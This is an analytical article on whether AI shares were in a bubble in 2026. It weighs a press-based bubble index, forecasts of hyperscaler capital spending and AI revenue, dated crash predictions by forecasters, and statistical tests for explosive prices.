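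The articles were far too gloomy. On average, they implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, about four times the historical frequency, according to a summary by Toby Nangle of the Financial Times quoted in Roush's *Business journalists and bubbles* (2026). The implied chance never fell below 12%, and the magazine printed bubble warnings in every month of the 170 years. *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, gives the actual six-month frequency as 5.7%, or roughly one crash every nine years.

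The Economist sounded worried so constantly that an investor who sold shares whenever it did would never have owned any. The researchers call this "crying wolf". Constant worry is no help in distinguishing dangerous years from safe ones, so the simplest version of both arguments fails, the one that treats the worry as a warning and the one that treats it as reassurance.

A bubble was much more likely when press warnings became much more intense than they had been historically. The index identified the dotcom boom, the American savings and loan crisis and the housing boom before 2008. Grotteria said that the press raises false alarms all the time but is sometimes right.

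CFi.CN says the index gave an accurate signal in 74% of bubble periods, but Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), a Swedish summary, gives 74% as a share of comparisons. Techkoll's wording suggests a standard test that compares a month from a bubble with one from ordinary times and checks whether the index was higher in the bubble month. Guessing would be right half the time, so 74% is useful but not impressive. If index scores in both kinds of month follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that goes off in a tenth of ordinary months would catch a little over a third of bubble months.

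CFi.CN also reports that the index reduced errors in forecasting the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11%. A typical error of 25 percentage points, for example, would fall to about 22. That is a real improvement, but an investor could not use it to choose which month to sell.

### The 97% estimate

The study estimated a 97% chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026. Wilkins reports 94% for the period before the dotcom crash. *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives 92% for the 2000 peak and says that this figure and the 97% come from a dynamic factor model. Such a model assumes that many scores move together because of one hidden quantity, here the strength of speculation, and estimates that quantity from the scores.

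One of the three models gave 97%, and the other two gave about 40%. Techkoll says 40% is still far above the historical average, so all three estimates are above average, but by different amounts. The models used the same articles and scores, so the difference comes from how the researchers chose to combine them. The 97% figure is the highest of the three estimates and should not be used to represent the whole study, though most headlines used it that way.

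The index's past successes may also overstate how well it can predict a crash in 2026. Recent text includes many accounts of how the booms of 1929 and 1999 ended. Unless the researchers prevented it, a language model trained on those accounts could score old articles as more ominous than they seemed to readers at the time, and it has no such hindsight when it scores articles from 2026.

The archive's 796,000 articles also represent a narrow range of opinion in the early years. Wilson wrote nearly all of The Economist during the Railway Mania, so the index for those years mostly measures his views. It scores the intensity of his warnings but doesn't show that he was worried about the wrong thing. The archive also stops in 2013, so the 2026 reading extends the index 13 years beyond the articles used to build it.

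Sputnik reports that a crash followed every time the index rose above 40 to 50%. But a frequency of 5.7% implies only about 20 crashes in 170 years, and the index probably crossed that level in just a few of them. The claim as reported also gives no period.

American indexes peaked within weeks of the September reading. But the study reached the press in mid-November, after prices had been falling for more than a month, so no investor could have sold in September because of it.

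### From "in a bubble" to "about to crash"

*New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) told business leaders on 25 November to prepare for a crash. But a market can be in a bubble for years, and *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out that none of the study's figures measures the probability of an imminent crash.

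The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that a market has a 3% chance of crashing in any six months outside a bubble, and uses three values for the chance during one. A 10% chance would make a bubble last five years on average, a 25% chance two years and a 50% chance one year. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them reliably.

| Chance that the market is in a bubble | Crash within six months if bubbles last five years | If they last two years | If they last one year |
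|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 10% | 24% | 49% |
| 70% | 8% | 18% | 36% |
| 40% | 6% | 12% | 22% |

Even at 97%, the probability of a crash within six months is below 50% in every column. At 40%, with long bubbles, it is barely above the historical frequency of 5.7%.

Much of the disagreement between Lamont and Wood comes from not separating whether there is a bubble from when it will burst. Lamont is right that people usually notice a bubble in the whole market. Wood is right that strong public worry about a bubble often comes well before a crash, or without one, but she has not shown that such worry makes a crash less likely.

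The evidence from individual shares fits too. Journalists used the word "bubble" thousands of times in 1999, but it rarely appeared in articles about the typical company whose shares were about to halve. Articles about the market tend to discuss whether prices are too high, while articles about a company are more likely to cover its products and analysts' earnings forecasts. A reader who worried about technology shares in general could therefore have seen almost no criticism of the ones she owned.

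## Forecasts of AI spending and revenue since 2023

Forecasts of what AI companies will spend and earn usually give an amount and a date, which few newspaper articles about an AI bubble do. Wall Street analysts have underestimated capital spending three years in a row. Revenue has been both higher and lower than expected. By late 2026, revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running at more than three times the rate the company had hoped for a year earlier, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was about a fifth short of its revenue plan.

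### Capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, pay for much of the world's AI infrastructure. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus (the average of analysts' estimates) implied that their spending would grow about 20% that year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). It grew more than 50% in both years.

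The table applies those 20% forecasts to the yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The January 2026 consensus comes from Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, which reports that estimates had risen $127 billion since the start of that winter's earnings season, to $667 billion.

| Forecast made | Consensus for the year | Implied growth | Spending | Growth | Spending above consensus |
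|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | about $185 billion | 20% | $241 billion | 56% | 30% |
| Start of 2025 | about $290 billion | 20% | $416 billion | 73% | 44% |
| January 2026 | about $540 billion | 30% | $740–800 billion expected | 78–92% | 37–48% |

The lower figure for 2026 is the sum of the company plans that Fortune reported in October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The higher figure is the August consensus in Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Some counts include Oracle, so small differences between the sources mean little.

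The early forecasts look like extrapolations from the years before the boom. Hyperscaler spending grew an average of about 17% a year from 2020 to 2023, despite a slight fall in 2023. Analysts then kept expecting growth to slow. In August 2025, Morningstar quoted estimates, collected by analysts at Roth, that the four companies would together increase their spending by only about $50 billion in 2026. The Roth analysts suspected that these estimates were too low, and the increase now looks like $320 billion or more.

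Goldman Sachs did better in December 2025 by comparing AI spending with earlier booms. AI spending then equalled about 0.8% of American output, while spending in other technology booms had peaked at 1.5% or more. The hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecommunications peak of the late 1990s. Goldman concluded that the consensus forecast of $527 billion might be as much as $200 billion too low, which was close to right. In January, Goldman analyst Ben Snider told clients that spending would exceed the consensus but grow more slowly than before, as Fortune (2026) reported. Spending did exceed the consensus, but its growth sped up.

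Some of the extra spending in 2026 went to higher prices rather than more computing, because memory chips and construction became much more expensive. Spending has also passed the telecommunications peak by Goldman's measure, but British railway companies exceeded that peak, relative to national output, in both of their booms.

The current consensus follows the same pattern as the earlier ones, with another large rise in 2027, to about $1.1 trillion, and then almost no growth until 2030. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that analysts have already raised their estimate of Alphabet's 2027 spending from $82 billion to $301 billion. The 2027 consensus could easily be too low again. But the three errors all come from a single boom, and forecasters who extrapolate recent growth will overestimate spending when the boom ends. In the telecommunications boom,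 forecasts were too high because companies trusted the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days.

### The revenue that chips require

The best-known estimate of what AI must earn is in *AI's $200B Question*, which David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published in September 2023. He assumed that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would soon be selling them at a rate of $50 billion a year. Each dollar spent on chips requires about another dollar for energy, buildings and equipment, which brings the total to $100 billion. If the companies selling AI products are to have half their revenue left after paying for computing, they must take in $200 billion.

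Cahn compared this with deliberately generous guesses about revenue. He assumed $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, $5 billion each for six other companies, and about $1 billion for OpenAI. That left a shortfall of at least $125 billion. In June 2024 he repeated the calculation in Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* and found a shortfall of $500 billion.

The table shows all four versions. The 2025 chip sales figure comes from Buteau, and the 2026 figure follows from Cahn's total. The last column assumes that chips earn money for five years.

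| Version | Nvidia's yearly sales ($ billion) | Total data-centre cost | Revenue needed | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| June 2024 | 150 | 300 | 600 | 120 |
| June 2025 | 210 | 420 | 840 | 168 |
| July 2026 | about 375 | 750 | 1,500 | 300 |

The last column matters because Cahn's totals cover the whole life of one year's chips. People often compare them with a single year's revenue, which makes the gap look several times larger than it is. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, for example, treats the $600 billion as an annual requirement.

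At the end of October 2026 Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion. OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month later. The combined $131 billion excludes what Microsoft, Google and Meta earn from their own AI products. It is more than three times the annual revenue needed to pay for the 2023 chips, and about four-fifths of the $160 billion needed for the 2023 and 2024 chips together. The first two gaps have therefore largely closed, though years after the chips were bought.

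The later chip purchases have created a larger gap. Paying for all four years of chips requires about $628 billion in revenue a year, and the two companies' run rate covers 21% of that. For 2025, Dubach roughly estimates direct AI revenue across the industry at $40 billion to $60 billion, which would have covered 12% to 18% of the $328 billion needed by then. On these rough figures, revenue has grown a little faster than the requirement. If chips last only three years, the requirement for 2026 rises to about $980 billion.

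Estimates of the revenue needed to justify AI spending depend heavily on the multiplier used. At a conference of the Milken Institute (2026), the consultant Matthieu Courtecuisse said that $1 trillion of capital spending would need $5 trillion of revenue, whereas Cahn's method gives $2 trillion. Cahn's first version left out any profit for the cloud companies that rent out the chips. If they keep 30% of what they charge, $100 billion of costs requires about $286 billion of revenue instead of $200 billion.

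Cahn's calculation assumes that AI firms can keep half their revenue after paying for computing, which means taking in $2 for each dollar they spend on it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents per dollar spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08, slightly more than the calculation requires.

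Cahn's predictions have been less accurate than his arithmetic. In June 2024 he wrote that the AI bubble was "reaching a tipping point" and expected Nvidia's next chip to bring a final surge in demand. Nvidia's sales have more than doubled since. His *AI in 2026* predicted delays in building data centres and faster adoption by users. He was right about adoption. By July he was writing that spending had accelerated, which does not rule out construction delays. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) says that AI coding has given data centres a clearer way to make money, but that it would take another breakthrough of that size to justify the numbers.

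### What the AI companies expected to earn

OpenAI and Anthropic know much more about their customers than outsiders do, but their forecasts have still been far off. The table includes OpenAI's 2025 projection, which The New York Times reported in September 2024, and Anthropic's target range, which Reuters reported in October 2025.

| Forecast | Made | Expected | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
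| OpenAI, revenue in 2025 | September 2024 | $11.6 billion | $13 billion | 12% above |
| Anthropic, run rate at the end of 2026 | October 2025 | $20–26 billion | $81 billion by 31 October | three to four times |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of 2026 | October 2026 | $70 billion | about $50 billion at the end of November | 29% below, with a month left |

Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to BriefGlance's *AI Capex Surge Expected to Continue as Hyperscalers Spend $700B in 2026*. It grew ninefold in ten months, to $81 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic calculates this figure by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions to a full year. For a company growing this fast, that method overstates what it earned over the past year. Anthropic's actual revenue for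 the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

OpenAI was also growing quickly until the autumn. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reported that its run rate passed $40 billion in August, about double the figure at the end of 2025. Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026) reported that the run rate was nearing $50 billion by September, and that in October the company expected it to reach $70 billion by year-end. Sales had just grown 50% in a quarter, so OpenAI could reach $70 billion with another quarter nearly as good.

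Instead, OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was roughly where it had been two months earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, attributes this partly to the poor reception of the company's latest model. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

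The companies correctly predicted that customers would spend a great deal on AI in 2026, but they were wrong about which of them would get the money. Forecasting one company's revenue requires predicting how good its next model will be compared with its rivals', because customers can switch within weeks. A forecast for the whole industry avoids that problem, but lenders and landlords still face it because their contracts are with particular companies.

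### What the sceptics of 2024 got wrong

In June 2024 Goldman Sachs (2024) published a research report that included interviews with two sceptics: Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won a share of the Nobel prize later that year. Their arguments combined claims about what AI could do, whether businesses would use it and whether anyone would profit, and these claims have not all turned out the same way.

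Covello estimated that the AI build-out would cost more than $1 trillion over several years and asked, in a passage reprinted by Willison (2024), "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He thought AI would have to solve extremely complex problems to repay that cost, but saw it being used to replace low-paid workers with very expensive technology. Even he underestimated the cost, because the four hyperscalers alone will have spent about $1.4 trillion from 2024 to 2026.

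His doubts about what AI could do look wrong. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Just over a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Covello guessed that investors might begin to lose enthusiasm if important uses of AI didn't become more apparent within 12 to 18 months, or by the end of 2025. Programming had clearly become one by then, and businesses have since paid for it on a large scale. In September 2025, Anthropic had 950 customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year. A year later it had more than 11,900, and about 250 of the later group were each paying at least $10 million.

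Covello's main concern was profit, and he may still be right about that. Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, excluding share-based pay and other non-cash charges, and its business generated more cash than it spent. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, but that $34 billion of this was an accounting charge. By contrast, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from operations in its latest quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The companies buying the chips won't know for years whether they will get their money back. Snider's January note also said that the profits needed to justify the spending wouldn't appear in 2026, and so far they haven't.

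Covello had also warned that building things the world has no use for "typically ends badly", as quoted in Axios' *AI's problem* (2024). People have found uses for AI, so if this boom ends badly, the cause will probably be something else, such as too much debt or too little profit on each sale.

Acemoglu's forecast was more precise and runs to 2034. He expected only a quarter of the tasks that AI could affect, or less than 5% of all work, to be worth automating within ten years. He concluded that AI would raise American productivity by about 0.5% and output by about 0.9% over the whole decade. The productivity gain is the share of tasks AI handles multiplied by the percentage it cuts from their cost, so handling 5% of tasks at a 10% saving gives 0.5%, while handling 20% at a 25% saving would give 5%.

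Acemoglu's estimate now looks weakest on the share of tasks worth automating, because AI has become far more capable and far cheaper since he made it. But doing tasks faster may not produce much more of what people want. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Software is one industry, companies may still be learning how to use the extra code, and Acemoglu's forecast has eight years left to run. Still, the result shows how he could be wrong about what AI can do and come close on productivity.

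### What makes the next forecast harder

AI is rapidly getting cheaper, which makes revenue hard to predict. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If prices fall as fast, customers must use 13 times as much of the same AI each year to keep revenue level. A 20-fold increase in use would then raise revenue by about 54%, and a 30-fold increase by about 131%. Customers often move to better models that use more computing, so revenue can keep rising. Forecasters have to estimate both price and use, and a modest error in either greatly changes the predicted revenue.

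Falling costs also reduce the value of chips that companies have already bought. When people told Cahn that AI chips were like railways, and that traffic would come eventually, he replied that a railway's owner has some control over prices on its route, while renting out chips was becoming a commodity business. Chips also go out of date. The model Nvidia announced in 2024 offered 2.5 times the performance at a 25% higher price, which halved the cost of each unit of computing. Chips bought in 2026 will be old by 2031, whereas track laid in the 1840s was still useful when the traffic arrived.

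Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, much longer than the chips last. Some of the spending is unrelated to AI.

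Commitments on this scale could keep spending high after investors lose confidence. Hyperscalers that have signed long contracts and earn large profits from other businesses seem more like the railway companies, which kept building long after their shares peaked, than the telecommunications firms, which soon had to stop.

AI developers are in a weaker position because they have no other business to pay for what they owe. Anthropic's commitments came to $900.9 billion at the end of September, nearly all for computing. About $452 billion of that falls due by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is roughly $106 billion a year, more than the company's current run rate. Anthropic would need revenue averaging about $220 billion a year to keep taking in two dollars for each dollar of computing. Some of the contracts require it to pay even if it uses less computing than it agreed to buy. Tully counted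 seven agreements worth $630 billion and found that 70% of their value could not be cancelled.

OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report (박, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, 2026). Paid evenly from 2027 to 2030, that would be almost $190 billion a year. The company projects revenue of $105 billion for 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027*, 2026). It has $130 billion in hand, enough to cover the $45 billion it expects to use up in 2026 and the $40 billion in 2027. But it has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the price it asked investors to pay.

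Rising capital spending reduces the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left from their operations after that spending. When the consensus forecast for 2026 was $667 billion, capital spending was on course to take about 92% of their operating cash flow, a larger share than in the dotcom boom. That implies operating cash flow of about $725 billion. If it hasn't risen since, Vanguard's figure of $777 billion for the year's capital spending would exceed it. The Next Web reports that the boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. A company in that position has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

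In July 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, pointed out that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were all predicting a huge acceleration in free cash flow in 2028, according to an article carried by StrictlyVC. The record of spending forecasts gives reason to doubt that prediction. The consensus is that capital spending will level off at about $1.2 trillion in 2028. If spending exceeds the forecast by 40% again, the companies will have to find another $480 billion.

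As in earlier booms, debt mainly affects how severe a bust is. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs thought the hyperscalers' strong finances would let them keep spending, and noted that investors were avoiding companies that were borrowing to build AI infrastructure while their profits were under pressure. Shareholders have supplied much of the AI developers' funding, including the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026, and they would bear the first losses. Forecasters have a harder time working out who has lent money to the builders and owners of the data centres, and whether those lenders could absorb the losses if tenants stopped paying.

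Suppliers have also been investing in their own customers. Nvidia has become a major investor in companies that develop AI models and build data centres, as IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX* describes. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion more in sales. This looks like evidence of demand, although no customer has yet paid for any AI. Under Cahn's method, those sales would require $40 billion of revenue. Equipment makers took a similar risk when they lent to telecommunications start-ups. Shares cannot default as loans can, but they can become worthless at the same time as the supplier's sales fall.

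These investments also affect the profits that investors use to judge whether shares are expensive. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported a combined $69.2 billion of gains from outside their normal operations in the first quarter of 2026, according to an analysis quoted by dshr (2026). The analysis attributes the gains to accounting rules that count a rise in the value of hard-to-sell holdings as income, and estimates that they raised the S&P 500's earnings for the quarter by about 12%. If AI companies' valuations fall, the same rules would count the declines as losses.

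Nvidia began to pull back from investing in its customers late in 2026. Its sales over the following year should give a better idea of how many chips the industry will buy without Nvidia's money.

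## Predictions of a fall in AI share prices

Whether the people who warned about AI shares were right depends on which shares they meant. By early December 2026 an index of chip companies had fallen by more than a third since June, while the S&P 500 was about 7% below its October high. The best-known warnings came before the chip index doubled, and few gave a date.

### Where AI shares stand

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which covers large chip companies, ended 2025 at 7,083 and reached a record 14,635 on 22 June 2026, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). It lost 20.6% in July, recovered part of the loss, and then lost 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November. It had last fallen by more than 10% in two consecutive months in 2008. Nvidia lost a quarter of its value in November.

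On 4 December the SOX closed at 9,362, about 36% below its record (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). Another 6.4% fall would leave it just over 40% below the record, past the usual threshold for a crash. But anyone who bought the index at the end of 2025 was still up 32%.

The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 the same day. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributes the drop to reports that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late and that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. Three days earlier, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) quoted an analyst who thought sellers were "running out of ammunition".

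### Capital Economics and its moving date

The research firm Capital Economics has been naming a year for the burst since 2024, so readers can follow how its forecast changed.

In 2024 Capital Economics expected the S&P 500 to reach 6,500 in 2025 and the AI bubble to burst in 2026, Arabian Business reported. The Wealth Advisor noted that this meant a further rise of about 20% before the burst. The index ended 2025 at about 6,850, so the forecast for that year was good. Around the end of 2025 the firm withdrew its prediction of a burst in 2026. Jonas Goltermann, its deputy chief markets economist, thought one unlikely that year because technology companies' earnings were still growing strongly and their older businesses were very profitable, according to Finance News Network's *Capital Economics*.

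By February 2026 the firm was predicting that the bubble would burst in 2027. *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that John Higgins, the firm's chief markets economist, saw a possible warning in the shares of small companies, which had begun to beat those of large ones in late 2025, as they had about 11 months before the dotcom peak. The same interval would put the AI peak in autumn 2026 rather than 2027, though a single precedent is weak evidence. In March Higgins concluded that the AI share bubble had already burst and said he was more worried about what was still developing, according to *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026). The chip index first closed above 10,000 in late April and then rose at least another 46%.

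Fortune (2026) reported that in June the firm expected a final surge to 8,250 by the end of 2026 and then a fall to 6,500 by the end of 2027. In November its chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood, forecast a further 12% fall by the end of 2027, with considerably larger falls in technology indexes (Ma, 2026). The 12% fall would again take the index to about 6,500.

The S&P 500 would have to rise 13% in less than four weeks to reach 8,250 by the end of 2026. If October turns out to have been the peak, the fall began in 2026, the year Capital Economics originally predicted before dropping that date. Dropping it was defensible given company earnings, and looked right for a while, as the index rose another 14% by October. In *The Weekly Briefing*, the firm says its markets team has been more optimistic than most for three years and that events bore this out. That is fair for share prices up to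 the autumn of 2026.

### Warnings without a date

Bloomberg's *BofA Says Record Number of Investors See Stocks Overvalued* (2025) reports that a record 91% of fund managers in Bank of America's August 2025 survey thought American shares were overvalued. That is a weaker claim than seeing a bubble, though people sometimes cite the figure as if 91% saw one. The survey covered 169 managers with $413 billion between them, according to Wealth Professional's *Investors call US stocks overpriced yet still chase the 'Magnificent 7'*, and 45% of them named the seven largest technology companies as the market's most crowded investment. Managers holding less than their usual share of American stocks outnumbered those holding more, so to some extent they had acted on their opinion, which cost them money.

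In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI. It did not say when a correction might happen or how large it might be. Central banks usually leave out these details, which makes it almost impossible to judge whether their warnings were right.

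Michael Burry, famous for betting against American housing before 2008, also bet against AI shares. A filing in November 2025 showed that his firm, Scion Asset Management, held options to sell shares in Nvidia and in the software company Palantir. Burry ended the firm's registration with the regulator that month and told clients that his estimate of what shares were worth had long differed from market prices. Nvidia's shares were at about $207 when the filing appeared and about $205 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $153 by the end of November. The filing gave neither the price nor the expiry date of the options, so outsiders cannot work out from it what the bet earned.

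Jeremy Grantham of GMO set no deadline for his forecast that the bubble would burst "sooner or later", but he defines a bubble precisely. In Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, it is a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation, a gap that should be rare if prices are normally distributed around the trend. GMO found more than 300 such cases across many kinds of asset, and only a few were lasting changes in value, which is good evidence that prices eventually return to trend. But Grantham also says that the American market has been in bubble territory for a prolonged period, so the definition is little help in deciding when to sell.

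### Dates for 2027 and 2028

In October and November 2026, with the S&P 500 at or just past its peak, several forecasters named dates. Joachim Klement of the investment bank Panmure Liberum, who had written that a bubble people talk about is unlikely to crash soon, expected the AI bubble to burst in 2027 or 2028 and the S&P 500 to fall 36%, to 5,000, by the end of 2027. Weeks earlier he had forecast 8,300 for the same date, according to 卞 (2026), in *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？*. He admitted that he might be too early and did not tell clients to sell, but advised them to move into food, tobacco and drug companies once the index fell below its 200-day average. Following this rule does not require predicting the peak. It resembles William Peter Hamilton's method in the 1920s, which lowered investors' returns somewhat but also reduced their risk.

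The same article reports that Ray Dalio, who had spoken of a "blow-off phase" in 1995, thought the market was nearing the point where the bubble would start to burst. His timing was far better than in 1995.

Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard gave the most detailed forecast, writing on 22 October that the boom would probably end early in 2028, with the S&P 500 falling 30% and technology shares 40% (董, *AI崩盘终极推演*). Gary Gensler, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said in mid-November that AI was "already a bubble". He expected a downturn to start before the presidential election of November 2028 (Wilkins 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”*). He compared the likely recession to the one after the dotcom crash and thought it would be milder than that of 2008 (财联社 2026, *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫*). When he spoke, the chip index had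 already fallen about 30%.

The dates given in these forecasts have not yet passed. In earlier booms, the usual mistake was to warn too soon. But if the highs of June and October 2026 were the peak, most of these forecasters predicted too late a date, and a client waiting until 2027 to sell has already lost money.

### What the optimists said

The best-documented optimistic forecast came from the Swiss bank UBS. In September 2025, UBS (2025) did not believe a bubble was forming and expected the S&P 500 to reach 6,800 by June 2026. The index was at about 7,370 in late June, so UBS was right about the direction but underestimated the rise. One of its reasons looks weaker. UBS was reassured that investors' borrowing to buy shares was 1.8% of the market's value, compared with 2.6% at the peak in March 2000. But by its own figures, the ratio had been 1.7% in May 1999, only ten months before that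 peak.

BNY's *Bubble or Is This Market Different?* argues that higher prices are justified because companies keep 14% of their revenue as profit, 1.6 times as much as in the dotcom era. The higher margin is a good reason to pay more for each dollar of sales. But profit already includes that margin, so it is a good reason to pay more for each dollar of profit only if it also means that profits will grow faster or be safer.

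Fund managers as a group became optimistic at a bad time. In August 2026 a net 56% of managers in the Bank of America survey held more shares than usual, the highest proportion since November 2021, and about 43% expected an economic boom, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Equity overweight surges to highest level since 2021 in BofA survey*. The S&P 500 peaked about two months later. In November 2025, when shares still had a long way to rise, these managers had worried about overinvestment (Fortune, 2025).

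In October 2026 the investor Michael Novogratz called AI the biggest bubble of our lifetimes but advised people to stay invested because he expected speculation to heat up further. The chip index fell 26% from the end of September to 4 December.

Ed Yardeni, who runs a research firm, said in November that the recent fall might be only a correction. He described the market as a "self-correcting bubble", in which worry about high prices keeps them from rising too far, and pointed out that chipmakers' shares cost less relative to their earnings than the market as a whole. That comparison is reassuring only if the earnings last. If customers cut their orders and a chipmaker's earnings halve, a share that cost 14 times earnings will cost 28 times earnings at the same price. Yardeni gave no deadline, so his view is no easier to score than Grantham's.

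The table shows the S&P 500's level on or near the date of each prediction for which that level is known. The index's early-October high was about 7,810.

| Call | Date | S&P 500 then | Change to October high | Change to 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics: burst in 2026 | 2024 | about 5,400 | +45% | +35% |
| Fund managers: overvalued | August 2025 | 6,350 | +23% | +15% |
| UBS: no bubble | September 2025 | 6,660 | +17% | +10% |
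| Bank of England: risk of correction | October 2025 | 6,750 | +16% | +8% |
| Grantham: bubble will burst | January 2026 | about 7,000 | +12% | +4% |
| Capital Economics: surge, then fall | June 2026 | 7,370 | +6% | −1% |
| Klement: 5,000 by end of 2027 | October 2026 | 7,810 | none | −7% |

So far, an investor in the whole market who sold on any warning before June 2026 would have done better by holding. Before dividends and interest, people who sold on the Bank of England's warning will come out ahead if the index falls to Capital Economics' figure of 6,500, and everyone else who sold will too if it falls to Klement's figure of 5,000.

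### A test for explosive prices

Most of these calls rest on judgement. Central banks also use a statistical test devised by the economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, which looks only at how a price moves. It is based on the equation

x_t = μ + δ × x_(t−1) + φ × (recent changes in x) + u_t,

where x is the price, often as a logarithm or relative to dividends, μ is a constant and u is unpredictable noise. If δ is 1, the price is a random walk, in which past rises say nothing about the next move. If δ is above 1, rises feed on themselves. With monthly data and δ at 1.03, a gap between the price and its old level tends to widen by 3% a month and to double in about two years. The test statistic is the estimate of δ minus 1, divided by its standard error. A large positive value rejects the random walk.

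Running this test once on a long history would miss a boom that had already collapsed, because the fall would cancel out the rise. Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore run it on many windows of data. To judge March 2000, they might start with the three years up to that month, extend the window back one month at a time to the start of the record, and keep the highest statistic. They repeat this for every month. An explosive period starts when the highest statistic rises above a critical value taken from simulated random walks, and ends when it drops back below.

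A rejection means a random walk would rarely produce a rise like this one. It doesn't show that the price was too high, or when or how far it will fall.

Researchers get quite different dates for the Nasdaq's explosive growth in the 1990s. An earlier version of the test, in which every window begins in the same month, puts the start in June 1995. Sarkar and Wells (2026) used their own version in *Is There an AI Bubble?* and dated the growth from April 1995 to September 2000. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found only a brief signal in May 1996 and a longer one from November 1999 to March 2000.

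These dates differ greatly in value as warnings. An investor who sold in June 1995 did so nearly five years before the peak, and even at its 2002 low the Nasdaq was about a fifth higher than when she sold. One who sold at the end of November 1999 missed a rise of about 50% but could later have bought back for a third of the price.

### Why the studies of AI shares disagree

Sarkar and Wells published their study in May 2026, a few weeks before chip shares peaked. They argue that the standard test is misleading when volatility changes. Its critical values assume that price movements stay about the same size, but AI shares go through calm and volatile periods. A few very large rises in a volatile period can dominate the regression and look like explosive growth, even if the next move is as unpredictable as ever. Their version allows for changing volatility and uses a different critical value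 for the end of a bubble than for the start, because a price behaves differently just after explosive growth.

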